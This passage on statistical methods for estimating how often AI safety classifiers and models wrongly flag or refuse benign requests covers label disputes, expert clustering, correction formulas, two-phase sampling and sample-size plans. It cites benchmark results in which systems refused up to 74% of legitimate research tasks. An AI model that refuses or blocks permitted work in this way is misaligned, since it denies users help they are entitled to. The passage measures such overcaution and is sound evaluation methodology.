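A dataset that keeps the individual votes lets later users choose their own rule for how much agreement a case needs. *A Validated Prompt Bank for Malicious Code Generation* (2026) publishes five votes beside each consensus label, although the votes come from language models. *Whose Gold?* (2026), a study of how the choice of annotators affects the evaluation of AI judges, could not use two of the four collections it examined because the annotators' identities had been discarded.

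Reporting disputed cases as a separate group hides the least information. *BioFirewall* separates arguable cases in a similar way. Its screening tool wrongly flagged 6.8% of 605 genes with no recorded hazard. For another 120 genes, whose effects depend on dosage, the paper counts a flag as correct and only a refusal as an error. The tool flagged all 120 and refused none. If the paper had counted these genes as ordinary benign cases, the false-flag rate would have been about 22%.

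The disputed group has to be large enough for its own calculation. Showing that the classifier flags fewer than 1% of disputed cases takes 299 such cases without a flag, so if a tenth of benign cases are disputed, the evaluator needs about 3,000 benign cases. The disputed share is hard to predict. In the surgical study, disputed videos made up 27% of the insufficient videos in the training data but only 16% in the test data. The researchers got 39 disputed test videos instead of the 58 they had planned, which reduced their chance of detecting an excess of errors.

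An evaluator who can't settle the disputed cases at all can still limit the damage, because the classifier's decision on each of them is known. Let A be the number of agreed benign cases, with a flags, and D the number of disputed cases, with f flags. The rate is lowest if every flagged disputed case is really harmful and every unflagged one benign, and highest in the opposite situation:

a/(A + D − f) ≤ rate ≤ (a + f)/(A + f)

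In the example, this gives a range from 0.045% to 0.161%, before accounting for sampling error. The 0.05% from the clear cases is therefore close to the most favourable interpretation of the data.

### The case for and against a clean reference set

Some evaluators want only cases that every expert calls benign, because a developer can defend a flag on a disputed case as a difference of opinion. Unanimous labels make it easier to compare developers whose policies differ. Excluding doubtful cases also matters when the false-flag rate is very low, because a few harmful cases mislabelled as benign can then outnumber the real false flags.

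For *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026), fifteen experts with PhDs wrote 542 biology prompts, including 144 that a model should always answer. Every prompt went through three rounds of review and needed consensus approval. The 144 include harmless questions about risky topics, so some may be hard for a classifier even though experts agree on the label. But because the set includes only prompts that experts agreed on, it can't be used to measure how often they disagree about real requests.

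The main objection to clean sets is that users do send disputed requests, and wrong interventions are probably most common among them. Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues (2026) took the opposite approach in *BioSecBench-Refusal*. Their 14 experts adapted 61 tasks from published research, and colleagues reviewed them. The researchers say these are not "perfectly safe" tasks that an ideal system would never refuse. Sixteen combinations of model and software refused between 7% and 74% of attempts. Some of those refusals might be defensible, so the figures measure how strict each system is, and only part of that is error.

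Both sets are small for measuring a low rate. Even if a system made no wrong refusals, the upper bound on its wrong-refusal rate would be 2.1% with the 144 prompts and 4.8% with the 61 tasks. Running each task three times, as Wintermute and colleagues did, adds little information if a system usually treats the same task the same way. *RefusalBench* (2026) is similar in size, with 141 prompts about biological research and a separate set of 15 that a model should refuse.

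Some cybersecurity researchers label more cases by not having an expert check each one. Five language models sorted the 1,554 prompts in the malicious-code collection into requests for working code and requests for knowledge. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026), a study of requests from people defending computer networks, used keyword rules to sort conversations and accepted some errors.

A clean set works well for repeatedly checking new versions of a classifier, where any flag deserves attention. To estimate how often users experience wrong interventions, the evaluator also needs the disputed cases and their share of the traffic.

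### Experts as clusters

A few experts usually do all the labeling, and each applies the same personal standard to hundreds or thousands of cases. In the example, a strict expert who calls every disputed case harmful would measure a rate of 0.05%, and a lenient one who calls them all benign would measure 0.145%. If half of all qualified experts are strict and half are lenient, the rates that single experts measure have a standard deviation of 0.0475 percentage points.

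With four experts dividing the cases equally, differences between the experts add a standard error of 0.0475/√4, or about 0.024 percentage points, however many cases they label. The sampling error from 15,351 independent cases at a rate of 0.1% is about the same size, at 0.026 points. As with clusters of users, only adding more experts reduces the error from differences between them.

The design effect gives the same result. The correlation ρ between two cases labelled by the same expert is only about 0.00023, but each expert labels about 3,838 cases, so the design effect is 1 + 3,837 × 0.00023, or about 1.9. With 300 cases per expert, it would be only 1.07.

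The share of cases judged benign is much more sensitive to the choice of experts. Lenient experts call all of these cases benign and strict experts call 90% of them benign, which makes ρ about 0.05. With 300 cases per expert, the design effect is about 17, so 1,200 labels from four experts give about as much precision as 72 labels from 72 different experts. An evaluator who uses a small pilot to predict how many cases will pass validation should therefore spread the pilot over several experts.

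A single expert can also create most of the apparent disagreement. Xiang and colleagues repeated their analysis on a second collection of surgical videos, in which 20 cases were disputed. In 18 of them, the same annotator was the only one who judged the exposure sufficient. The researchers treat the result only as a hypothesis, and warn that tests overstate the evidence when they ignore that the same raters judged multiple cases.

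Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, estimated how many extra ratings this requires when evaluators compare two AI models. They simulated comparisons from real ratings of social-media comments, labelled in batches of 20. When the simulation ignored the batches, 500 ratings were enough to detect the worse model by its accuracy. When it resampled whole batches together with their raters, 2,500 were needed. For several other measures, the number only doubled. These figures don't carry over to false-intervention rates, but they come from the same dependence between one person's labels.

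Evaluators can reduce the problem by assigning cases to experts at random, so that the strictest expert doesn't read all the virology cases. If several experts also read some of the same cases, evaluators can separate differences between experts from differences between cases. Bentley and colleagues rotated their six clinicians across the conversations and checked agreement after every 30.

If the developer's policy is that these particular experts define what counts as benign, their leniency adds no sampling error, just as differences between 40 client firms add none to a claim about those same 40. The rate is correct by that panel's standard, but another panel might measure a different rate. *Whose Gold?* therefore asks researchers to report who the annotators were along with any result that depends on their labels.

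## What do wrong labels do to a low rate, and can fewer expert labels suffice?

Experts also make plain mistakes, and some test sets have labels that no expert checked. The mistake that matters most for a false-intervention rate is labelling a harmful case benign. The classifier will probably flag the case, correctly, and the evaluator will count that flag as a false intervention.

Suppose a share ε of the cases labelled benign is in fact harmful. The classifier flags those at its true-positive rate and flags the remaining 1 − ε at its false-positive rate, so the evaluator observes

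observed rate = (1 − ε) · FPR + ε · TPR

Suppose a classifier has an FPR of 0.1% and a TPR of 95%, and that ε, the share of benign-labelled cases that are actually harmful, is 0.5%. Among 100,000 cases labelled benign, 99,500 are benign, and the classifier wrongly flags about 100 of them. The other 500 are harmful, and it correctly flags 475. The evaluator counts both groups of flags as false positives and reports an FPR of 0.57%, almost six times the true rate.

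| Harmful cases among those labelled benign | Observed rate (true FPR 0.1%) |
| --- | --- |
| 0.01% | 0.11% |
| 0.1% | 0.19% |
| 0.5% | 0.57% |
| 1% | 1.05% |
| 5% | 4.8% |

A larger sample doesn't remove the bias from wrong labels. If 0.5% of the "benign" labels are wrong, the 95% interval from a million cases would run from 0.56% to 0.59%, well above the true rate of 0.1%. To keep the bias below a tenth of the true rate, no more than about one in 9,500 "benign" labels can be wrong.

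The formula may overstate the effect of wrong labels, because harmful cases that an expert mislabels as harmless are probably subtle, and the classifier may miss many of them too. If the classifier caught only 30% of them, the observed rate would be 0.25%.

ε depends on the share of harmful cases in the collection the experts label. Suppose they miss one harmful case in five. If half of 10,000 cases are harmful, they label 6,000 cases benign, of which 1,000 are harmful, so ε is about 17%. If only ten of 10,000 ordinary conversations are harmful, they miss two, and ε is 0.02%. These errors make the first measurement useless but raise the second only from 0.1% to 0.12%.

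An evaluator who knew ε and the TPR could subtract the excess: FPR = (observed rate − ε · TPR)/(1 − ε). But the result depends heavily on ε. If the evaluator believes ε is 0.6% when it is 0.5%, the corrected rate is 0.005% instead of 0.1%.

### The Rogan–Gladen correction

W. J. Rogan and B. Gladen published a general form of this subtraction in 1978, for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test. It applies to any labeller with known error rates. Suppose a language model reads n conversations and reports those that contain a wrong intervention. Its sensitivity, Se, is the share of wrong interventions that it recognises. Its specificity, Sp, is the share of all other conversations that it correctly leaves alone. If p is the true share of conversations with a wrong intervention, the model reports a share

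q = Se · p + (1 − Sp) · (1 − p)

and solving for p gives

p = (q + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

The evaluator has to estimate Se from n₁ conversations that experts know to contain a wrong intervention, and Sp from n₀ that they know contain none. All three estimates carry sampling error, and the variance of the corrected rate is approximately

Var(p̂) ≈ 1/(Se + Sp − 1)² · [ q(1 − q)/n + p² · Se(1 − Se)/n₁ + (1 − p)² · Sp(1 − Sp)/n₀ ]

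The factor in front grows as the labeller becomes less accurate. It is 1.2 when Se and Sp are both 95%, and 25 when both are 60%. The bracket multiplies the error in Se by p², which is tiny for a rare event, and the error in Sp by (1 − p)², which is almost 1. Nearly all the uncertainty about Sp therefore carries through to the result.

Suppose a language model with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99.5% labels 100,000 conversations, of which 0.1% are truly wrong interventions. It labels 0.59% as wrong interventions, and the correction recovers 0.1% if the evaluator knows both error rates exactly. If the evaluator instead estimates them from 100 wrong interventions and 2,000 other conversations, the corrected rate has a standard error of 0.18 percentage points, and its interval runs from below zero to about 0.45%. Almost 98% of the variance comes from the specificity estimate. The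 model is expected to mislabel ten of the 2,000 conversations, but if it mislabels eight, the corrected rate is 0.21%, and if it mislabels twelve, the corrected rate is negative.

The evaluator could bring the half-width down to half the rate by doubling the sample to 200,000 conversations and having experts check about 226,000 conversations for the specificity estimate. Measuring the rate directly to the same precision takes 15,351 expert labels. The correction is therefore a poor choice whenever the rate is smaller than the labeller's rate of false reports.

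The Rogan–Gladen correction works much better where the event is common. In *Counting the Uncounted*, Rafe and Das (2026) searched 5,018,079 Texas police crash reports for mentions of a pregnant person, which appear in about one report in a thousand. A keyword search picked out 6,840 reports, and a language model called Jev then read each one and confirmed 5,333. Rafe and Das applied the correction only to the 6,840, about 78% of which really described a pregnancy. Across all five million reports, a false-positive rate of just 0.1% would mean about 5,000 false positives, almost as many as the real cases.

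Their specificity estimate shows how much this restriction matters. Human coders had identified 27 reports in the checked sample that did not describe a pregnancy. Jev classified all 27 correctly, but the 95% upper bound on its error rate for such reports is still about 10%. At that rate, there would be about 150 false positives among the roughly 1,480 reports that matched a keyword but described no pregnancy, or 3% of the total. The same rate across all five million reports would mean half a million false positives.

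A bootstrap can't estimate uncertainty when the sample contains no errors, so Rafe and Das instead drew the specificity from a beta distribution based on the Jeffreys prior.

### Why experts may only need to read the flags

Another way to deal with poor specificity is to have people verify everything that the labeller reports. False reports then drop out, and only missed cases remain a problem. Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*, planned their samples this way. They built language-model "scanners" that read records of AI agents at work and look for faults in the test, such as a broken tool or a visible answer. If the faults occur at a rate p₀ and a reader notices a share Se of them, the number of records that must come back clean is

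n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − Se · p₀)

To rule out a rate of 5%, the formula requires 59 records with a perfect reader, about 75 with a human who notices 80% of the faults, and about 120 with a scanner that notices half. For a limit of 2.5%, it requires 119 with the perfect reader and 239 with the scanner. (The paper gives 99 and 199, which are the numbers for a limit of 3%.) For a limit of 0.1%, a perfect reader needs 2,995 clean cases, and one who notices 80% of the faults needs 3,744.

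The task is even easier when a safety classifier logs its interventions, because every wrong intervention is a flag and experts can find them all by reading only the flags. This is a two-phase design, in which the classifier runs on a large sample of traffic and experts label a chosen part of it.

Suppose the classifier flags 150 of 100,000 conversations, and experts judge 100 of those 150 benign. The false-intervention rate is 100 in 100,000, or 0.1%. If the flags are independent, the exact 95% interval runs from about 0.08% to 0.12%. This estimate took 150 expert labels. If the experts had labelled all 100,000 conversations, they would have found the same 100 wrong flags. They would have used the other 99,850 labels only to count the benign conversations, which is the denominator of the rate.

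When harmful traffic is rare, dividing by all conversations instead of only the harmless ones hardly changes the rate. For example, 100 wrong interventions in 100,000 conversations is a rate of 0.1%. If 0.1% of the conversations are harmful, the rate among harmless ones is 100 in 99,900, or 0.1001%. If 2% are harmful, it is 100 in 98,000, or 0.102%. Both differences are far smaller than the sampling error.

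The experts could read fewer than 150 flags. If they read a random half of the flags and double the number they judge benign, the half-width grows only from 0.020 to 0.023 percentage points. The two-phase design removes most of the labelling, which is usually the expensive part, but the classifier still has to process the same number of conversations, and flags that cluster by user still widen the interval by a factor of the square root of the design effect.

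Expert mistakes now have a limited effect on the estimate. If the experts misjudge one flag in ten, in both directions, they miss ten of the 100 benign flags and count five of the 50 harmful ones as benign, so they report 0.095% instead of 0.1%. If they mistook every harmful flag for a benign one, they would report 0.15%, which is the flag rate, so their mistakes can't push the estimate any higher. With only 150 cases to read, the evaluator can have two or three experts label each one.

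The same approach also works on the contaminated test set. Its 100,000 "benign" cases produced about 575 flags, 475 of them on harmful cases. If experts reread all the flagged cases and correctly judge 95% of the harmful ones and 95% of the benign ones, the reported rate falls from 0.57% to 0.12%.

### What can spoil the two-phase design

Reviewers who know that the classifier flagged a conversation may look harder for a problem in it. If they wrongly accept 20 of the 100 benign flags as correct, the reported rate falls from 0.1% to 0.08%, a change as large as the sampling half-width. Mohl and colleagues' reviewers could see the scanners' output while they graded the test records, which may explain some of the agreement between the reviewers and the scanners. Rafe and Das hid the model's probabilities from their coders and gave them only the text, in shuffled order.

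An evaluator can hide from labellers which conversations were flagged by mixing them with unflagged ones. Adding 150 unflagged conversations doubles the labelling but also lets the evaluator check the denominator. If none of the 150 is harmful, the rule of three gives a 95% upper confidence bound of about 2% on the harmful share of unflagged traffic.

Having experts read only the flagged conversations loses most of its advantage when a large share of conversations is harmful. Suppose attackers produce 30% of the 100,000 conversations and the classifier catches 90% of those. It flags 27,000 harmful conversations and, at an FPR of 0.1%, 70 benign ones. The experts would read 27,070 flags, and if they mistook just 1% of the harmful ones for benign, they would wrongly add 270 to the count of 70 false positives. Test sets built for red-teaming have the same problem, because the harmful share is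 often half or more.

Privacy rules may also keep reviewers from reading some of the traffic. Suppose they may read only 90 of the 150 flagged conversations and judge 60 of those benign. Scaling up to all 150 again gives an estimate of 100 wrong flags, but this assumes that the unread conversations are benign as often as the ones reviewers read. That assumption is doubtful if, say, the unread conversations all come from business customers in pharmaceuticals. Without it, the number of wrong flags could be anything from 60 to 120.

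Finally, the design needs a record of every intervention. When an AI model itself declines a request in ordinary prose, the refusal may not be logged, and a person or a program has to find it in the text.

### Double sampling when there are too many flags

A large service may produce more flags than experts can read. A language-model judge could read them all, but it makes mistakes. In 1970, the statistician Aaron Tenenbein described double sampling for this kind of problem. A cheap, fallible method classifies all N cases, and an expensive, accurate one classifies a random n of them.

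Let q̂ be the share of all N flags that the judge calls benign. In the random subsample, let P₁ be the share that experts call benign among the flags the judge called benign, and P₀ the same share among those it called harmful. The estimated share of benign flags is

p̂ = q̂ · P₁ + (1 − q̂) · P₀

Suppose the classifier raises 10,000 flags, two-thirds of them benign, and the judge labels 90% of each kind correctly. It then labels 6,333 flags benign. Experts review a random 300 flags. They confirm 180 of the 190 that the judge labeled benign, and find that 20 of the 110 it labeled harmful are also benign. The estimated benign share of all flags is therefore 0.633 × 180/190 + 0.367 × 20/110, or 66.7%.

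The variance of this estimate in large samples is

Var(p̂) ≈ p(1 − p) · [ (1 − K)/n + K/N ]

where K is the squared correlation between the judge's verdicts and the experts'. The better they agree, the more the variance depends on the large N and the less on the small n. In the example K is 0.61, and the half-width is 3.4 percentage points. The 300 expert labels alone would give 5.3 points, and the Rogan–Gladen correction with the same 300 labels would give 4.4. Double sampling makes the 300 labels worth about 740.

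Double sampling saves many expert labels only when K is high, and K is low for rare events unless the judge is almost perfect. If wrong interventions occur in 0.1% of conversations and the language model with 90% sensitivity and 99.5% specificity reads all traffic, K is 0.14, so the model would reduce the number of expert labels by at most 14%. Even a less accurate judge is far more useful when it reads only flagged conversations, because most of them may be benign and the judge's errors are small by comparison.

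Asking the same judge several times is a poor substitute for expert labels because its answers to the same case are too similar. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* tested seven openly available models on VerifyBench, where the judge decides whether an answer to a reasoning question matches a reference. Ten ratings of an item were worth between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones, so a majority vote can't remove the judge's errors. In a simulation where 30% of items were truly positive, the judge wrongly accepted 15% of the negative items and wrongly rejected 10% of the positive ones, and a single rating per item gave an estimate of 37.5%. With a correlation of 0.9 between ratings, the majority of ten ratings was no better, at about 38%.

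The same study also examined statistical models that estimate a judge's error rates from its repeated answers, without expert labels. The standard version assumes that the repetitions are independent, so it counts a consistently repeated mistake as evidence of accuracy. It underestimated the total error rate in all 42 combinations of model, instructions and test set, and its "95%" interval for the rate of wrong acceptance never contained the true value.

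A beta-binomial version that allows for the correlation did much better on VerifyBench, with about 90% coverage. Revealing the true labels of 10% of the items helped more, cutting the average error in the estimated share from 12.2 percentage points to 2.7 where the judge was better than chance. The researchers balanced those labels using the true answers, which they say overstates the benefit. An error of 2.7 points would be serious for a false-intervention rate of 0.1%, but may be acceptable for the share of flags that are benign.

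### Reading some cases more often than others

Tenenbein's subsample gives every case the same chance of an expert label. It is often better to favour the cases that are likely to matter and correct for this afterwards. If case i has a probability aᵢ of receiving a label, the evaluator gives each labelled case a weight of 1/aᵢ. With Lᵢ = 1 for labelled cases and 0 for the others, and Yᵢ = 1 for a wrong intervention, the estimated rate is

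p̂ = (1/N) · Σ Lᵢ · Yᵢ / aᵢ

Inverse-probability weighting multiplies each labeled case by one divided by its chance of being labeled. A case with a one-in-ten chance counts ten times if it is labeled, so on average every case counts once. The estimate is unbiased as long as every case that could be a wrong intervention has some chance of being labeled.

Leaving out the weights can be very misleading. Mohl and colleagues aimed to have people grade 25 flagged and 25 unflagged records from each benchmark, so flagged records were heavily over-represented. One scanner caught 14 of the 20 ambiguous answer formats the graders confirmed, an unweighted sensitivity of 70%. The six it missed came from the much larger pool of unflagged records, so each represented many others. Weighting lowered the sensitivity estimate to 25%, with an interval from 13% to 51%.

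Weighting saves labels when the score that sets the sampling probabilities catches nearly every case that counts. Suppose a judge searches 100,000 conversations for refusals that no log recorded and marks 1,000 as possible wrong refusals. Experts read all 1,000 and a random one in a hundred of the other 99,000. If they find 80 wrong refusals among the marked conversations and none among the others, the estimate is 0.08%. If they find one among the others, it counts as 100 and the estimate rises to 0.18%. Even if they find none, reading 990 unmarked conversations can't rule out a true rate up to 0.3 percentage points higher. The classifier's own flags are the ideal score because they include every wrong intervention.

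Rafe and Das had to check for missed cases in the same way, because the keyword search could overlook a pregnancy. Jev read 499,306 of the roughly five million reports without a keyword, about one in ten, and marked 45. Coders reached a decision on 42 of these and confirmed 14, which implies about 148 missed reports in Texas. The final estimate was 5,467 reports, with a 95% interval from 5,306 to 5,577. Reports without a keyword added less than 3% to the total, but establishing that took half a million model readings, more than any team of experts could have done.

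Pinterest uses unequal probabilities every day to measure harm on its platform. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy‑Violating Content with ML‑Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe the system, which estimates the share of all views that go to content that breaks a given policy. In its main form, the chance of drawing an item is proportional to its number of views multiplied by a risk score from an existing safety model. With Cᵢ for the views of item i, Yᵢ = 1 if it breaks the policy, and aᵢ for the probability of choosing it on each draw, the estimate is

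Σ (Cᵢ · Yᵢ / aᵢ) / Σ (Cᵢ / aᵢ)

with both sums over the sampled items. Because aᵢ is proportional to views times score, the views cancel and each item counts in inverse proportion to its score. The score affects which items the system labels, but an outdated score leads to wider intervals, not to a systematic error.

For the same number of labels, sampling by score as well as views found between 6 and 11.4 times as many violating items as sampling by views alone. The reduction in labels needed may be smaller than that, because a violating item with a very low score gets a very large weight, and Dobi and colleagues warn that a few such items can dominate a day's estimate. They therefore report next to each result an effective sample size that accounts for unequal weights but not for clustering.

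At Pinterest, a language model assigns the labels, and people check a random sample of them. With 10,000 to 100,000 labels a day, depending on the policy, Pinterest can detect a week-to-week change of 5% to 6.5% of the average. Dobi and colleagues give the Rogan–Gladen formula as an option but prefer to leave the main figure uncorrected and monitor the labeller's error rates. They add that when label quality is the limiting factor, more labels alone don't make the figure more trustworthy.

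Leaving out the correction is easier to defend for a trend than for a level. If the labeller's error rates stay constant, the change in the measured share equals the true change multiplied by Se + Sp − 1, so the false reports cancel out of the difference. But they still make the relative change look smaller. With a specificity of 99.5% and a sensitivity of 90%, halving the true rate from 0.1% to 0.05% lowers the measured rate from 0.59% to 0.54%, a fall of only 8%.

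### Stopping as soon as the labels suffice

Because expert labels are expensive, an evaluator may want to stop labeling once the result is clear, but ordinary confidence intervals aren't valid when used this way. Xu, Karampatziakis and Mineiro (2024) combined inverse-probability weighting with a test that stays valid however often the evaluator checks the results, in *Active, anytime-valid risk controlling prediction sets*. They mention using it to set a safety classifier's cutoff, where the error of concern is letting a harmful answer through. The method works the same way for wrong interventions.

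The test is an imaginary bet that the rate lies below a limit p₀. The evaluator starts with a stake of 1 and multiplies it after each case by

1 + λ · (p₀ − Lᵢ · Yᵢ / aᵢ)

where λ is the size of the bet. Cases without a wrong intervention raise the stake slightly, and each wrong intervention cuts it. If the true rate is at or above the limit, the stake has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, so the evaluator can pass the classifier as soon as it does.

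If every case is labelled, the limit is 0.1% and the bet is the largest permitted, the stake reaches 20 after 2,995 clean cases and a single wrong intervention reduces it to zero, which makes this equivalent to the zero-flag plan. With a smaller bet of λ = 0.5, the stake takes 5,993 clean cases to reach 20, but each wrong intervention adds only about 1,385 cases. The evaluator no longer has to choose the number of allowed flags in advance.

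Labelling cases at random doesn't reduce the number of labels needed here either. If each case has a one-in-ten chance of being labelled, the largest permitted bet shrinks, so a clean run takes about 30,000 cases and still needs about 3,000 labels. To need fewer labels, a policy has to label the informative cases more often.

### Prediction-powered inference

Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced prediction-powered inference in 2023. It resembles double sampling, but accepts any prediction, including a probability. A model produces a prediction f(Xᵢ) for each of N unlabelled cases, and experts label a separate random sample of n cases from the same population. The estimate is the average prediction plus the average amount by which the predictions fall short of the experts' labels:

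p̂ = (1/N) · Σ f(Xᵢ) + (1/n) · Σ (Yⱼ − f(Xⱼ))

If the model overcounts wrong interventions, the second sum is negative and removes the excess. The estimate is therefore unbiased however poor the model is. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* compares such methods with its own and likewise attributes their validity to how the evaluator draws the labelled sample, with no assumption needed about how the model errs.

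A poor model does make the estimate less precise. The variance is

Var(p̂) = Var(f)/N + Var(Y − f)/n

With the expert labels alone, the variance of the estimate would be Var(Y)/n. When N is very large, prediction-powered inference saves labels only if Var(Y − f) is smaller than Var(Y). For yes-or-no predictions of a rare event, Var(Y) is about p and Var(Y − f) is about the share of cases that the model gets wrong, so the model has to be wrong less often than the event occurs. At a rate of 0.1%, that means fewer than one mistake in 1,000 conversations. The language model with 99.5% specificity makes about five, so using its predictions would multiply the variance by about five.

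A common refinement multiplies the predictions by a factor between 0 and 1, chosen to minimise the variance. This prevents the loss and, in large samples, gives about the same precision as double sampling. The saving for this model is therefore again about 14%. Even the simple version cuts the required number of expert labels by more than half when applied to the 10,000 flags instead, where the judge is right 90% of the time and two-thirds of cases are benign.

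## What does a complete plan look like in numbers?

Suppose an evaluator expects a false-intervention rate of about 0.1% per conversation and wants to know it to within 0.05 percentage points. The Wald formula gives 15,351 independent conversations. Keeping the upper limit of the exact interval within 0.05 points of the estimate takes about 24,000, with 24 wrong flags expected, so the evaluator uses the larger number. The conversations come from users who agreed to take part, ten from each. With an intraclass correlation of 0.05, the design effect is 1.45, which raises the requirement to 34,800 usable conversations from 3,480 users.

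### Allowing for unusable conversations

If experts can use only 60% of the collected conversations because the rest lack the context needed to judge them, and each user loses four out of ten, the design effect falls to 1 + 5 × 0.05 = 1.25. The evaluator then needs 24,000 × 1.25 = 30,000 usable conversations, so collecting 30,000 / 0.6 = 50,000 is enough. Dividing the original 34,800 by 0.6 gives 58,000, which is too high because 34,800 corrects for ten correlated conversations per user when only six are left.

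The answer depends on how the losses fall. Rutterford, Copas and Eldridge (2015), in *Methods for sample size determination in cluster randomized trials*, give a design effect that includes them. If m is the number of conversations collected per user, u the usable share, and τ the correlation within users between whether one conversation is usable and whether another is, it equals

[1 + (um − 1)ρ + (1 − u)(1 + (m − 1)τ)ρ] / u

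When every user loses the same share of conversations, τ is −1/(m − 1), the last term in the bracket is zero, and the result is 50,000. When conversations drop out at random, τ is 0 and the evaluator needs 50,800. It needs the extra 800 because some users keep four conversations and others eight, and unequal clusters are slightly less efficient. When 40% of users drop out entirely, τ is 1 and the remaining users still have ten conversations each, so 58,000 is correct.

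Real losses probably lie between these cases. If a user writes in a language that none of the experts can read, all of that user's conversations are lost, while a truncated conversation can come from anyone. Rutterford and colleagues note that studies rarely publish τ and recommend trying a range of values. Here the total varies by only 16% across the whole range, so 58,000 is a reasonable choice for a cautious evaluator. All three figures are valid only when usability is unrelated to flags, which is untrue if experts mostly discard disputed conversations.

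### The cost in expert hours

Experts often have to read a conversation to find out that it is unusable, so the plans in which they label everything need one reading for each conversation collected. For the next table, we assume that each reading takes five minutes. For the two-phase plans, in which experts mainly read flagged conversations, we also assume that a third of flags are correct, which makes the flag rate 0.15%.

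| Plan | Users | Conversations | Expert readings | Hours |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wald formula, one conversation per user | 15,351 | 15,351 | 15,351 | 1,279 |
| Exact interval, one per user | 24,000 | 24,000 | 24,000 | 2,000 |
| Ten per user, all usable | 3,480 | 34,800 | 34,800 | 2,900 |
| Ten per user, 60% usable, even losses | 5,000 | 50,000 | 50,000 | 4,167 |
| Ten per user, 60% usable, random losses | 5,080 | 50,800 | 50,800 | 4,233 |
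| Ten per user, 60% usable, whole users lost | 5,800 | 58,000 | 58,000 | 4,833 |
| Two-phase, all usable | 3,480 | 34,800 | 52 | 4 |
| Two-phase, 60% usable, even losses | 5,000 | 50,000 | 375 | 31 |

In the last row, experts read 75 flags and 300 randomly chosen unflagged conversations. They need the unflagged ones to estimate the usable share, which is part of the denominator. That estimate has a relative half-width of about 9%, which is negligible compared with the 50% the plan allows for the rate.

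In the first two-phase plan, three experts could read every flagged conversation and settle disagreements by majority vote, with 300 unflagged conversations mixed in so the experts can't tell which were flagged. That would take 1,056 readings, or 88 hours, which is only about 2% of the time needed to label 50,000 conversations.

### Which assumption matters most

The next table changes one assumption at a time. The starting point is ρ = 0.05, a true rate of 0.1%, ten conversations per user and a usable share of 60% with even losses. The target stays at 0.05 percentage points. The two-phase columns assume no conversations are dropped.

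| Assumption | Conversations if experts read everything | Conversations in the two-phase plan | Flags to read |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting point | 50,000 | 34,800 | 52 |
| ρ = 0 | 40,000 | 24,000 | 36 |
| ρ = 0.1 | 60,000 | 45,600 | 68 |
| ρ = 0.3 | 100,000 | 88,800 | 133 |
| True rate 0.05% | 33,300 | 23,200 | 23 |
| True rate 0.2% | 80,200 | 55,800 | 140 |
| Usable share 30% | 88,000 | 34,800 | 52 |
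| Usable share 90% | 37,300 | 34,800 | 52 |
| Very uneven users (coefficient of variation 2) | 98,000 | 82,800 | 124 |

If experts read everything, doubling ρ adds 20% to the sample, while doubling the true rate adds 60% and halving the usable share adds 76%. But ρ is the most troublesome assumption because the evaluator knows least about it. The evaluator can measure the usable share fairly well in a pilot and can see from the developer's logs how unevenly people use the service. With only a handful of flags, though, the evaluator can't tell whether ρ is 0.05 or 0.3, and 0.3 requires twice as large a sample.

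With two conversations per user instead of ten, the two-phase plan needs 25,200 conversations at ρ = 0.05 and 31,200 at ρ = 0.3, but it also needs at least 12,600 users. If the evaluator can sample conversations at random from a large service, about 24,000 conversations are enough.

The table keeps the half-width at 0.05 percentage points, so a higher rate needs a larger sample. If the half-width is instead set to half the true rate, a lower rate needs a larger sample. With experts reading every conversation, the sample is then 100,000 conversations at a true rate of 0.05% and 25,000 at 0.2%.

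### What to decide before collecting data

The evaluator should first write down the unit and the population. In this example, the unit is a conversation and the population is all benign conversations on the service in a given month. The evaluator also has to say what counts as benign and whether a conversation with several wrong flags counts once.

The plan must include from the start any group that needs its own estimate. A language with 5% of the traffic would contribute about 1,740 of the 34,800 conversations and fewer than two expected wrong flags. Under the beta-binomial model with ρ = 0.05, the chance of seeing none is about 24%. Measuring that language's rate to within 0.05 percentage points takes another 34,800 conversations if its rate is also near 0.1%. Five such languages would need 174,000 conversations, but under the two-phase plan experts would read only about 261 flags instead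 of labelling every conversation.

If the evaluator samples each language equally, they have to weight each language's rate by its share of traffic to get the overall rate. Naming the groups in advance prevents the evaluator from searching dozens of topics and reporting the one that looks worst or best. Even with ten groups chosen beforehand, there is about a 40% chance that at least one of ten independent 95% intervals misses its group's true rate.

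### Why the threshold needs a separate sample

A developer usually sets a classifier's threshold by scoring benign conversations and choosing a cutoff that flags few of them. If the developer scores 24,000 benign conversations, with no ties, and sets the threshold at the 24th-highest score, the classifier flags exactly 24 of them, or 0.1%, whatever the true rate. An evaluator who calculated an exact interval from these 24 flags would always get 0.064% to 0.149%.

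Zwart (2026), in *Conformal Tradeoffs*, explains the problem for conformal prediction, a family of methods that set thresholds by ranking scores. The ranking fixes the total number of flags, so a flag on one conversation leaves fewer for the others. The flags are therefore not independent, and the binomial formulas don't apply. Zwart's solution is to freeze the threshold and count flags in a separate sample, where the exact interval is valid again.

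The threshold-setting sample provides some information about the true rate. Zwart gives the distribution of the true rate across repeated threshold-setting samples, for independent cases drawn from the same population as future traffic. In this example it is Beta(24, 23,977), so 95% of thresholds set this way would have a true rate between 0.064% and 0.144%. A fresh sample of the same size would give an interval about as narrow. But the developer has to assume that the new traffic resembles the old, and can't check this from the 24 flags. If the traffic differs, a fresh sample could show a rate of 0.3%.

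Guarantees from threshold-setting methods have a related limit. The method in *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding* (2026) caps the chance of an unnecessary intervention on a safe output, but only on average over the samples that could have been used to set the threshold. A threshold at the 24th-highest of 24,000 scores meets a 0.1% cap on average, yet there is about a 47% chance that its true rate is above 0.1%. Zwart's correction is to choose a stricter threshold. At the 16th-highest score, the developer can be 95% confident that the true rate is below 0.1%.

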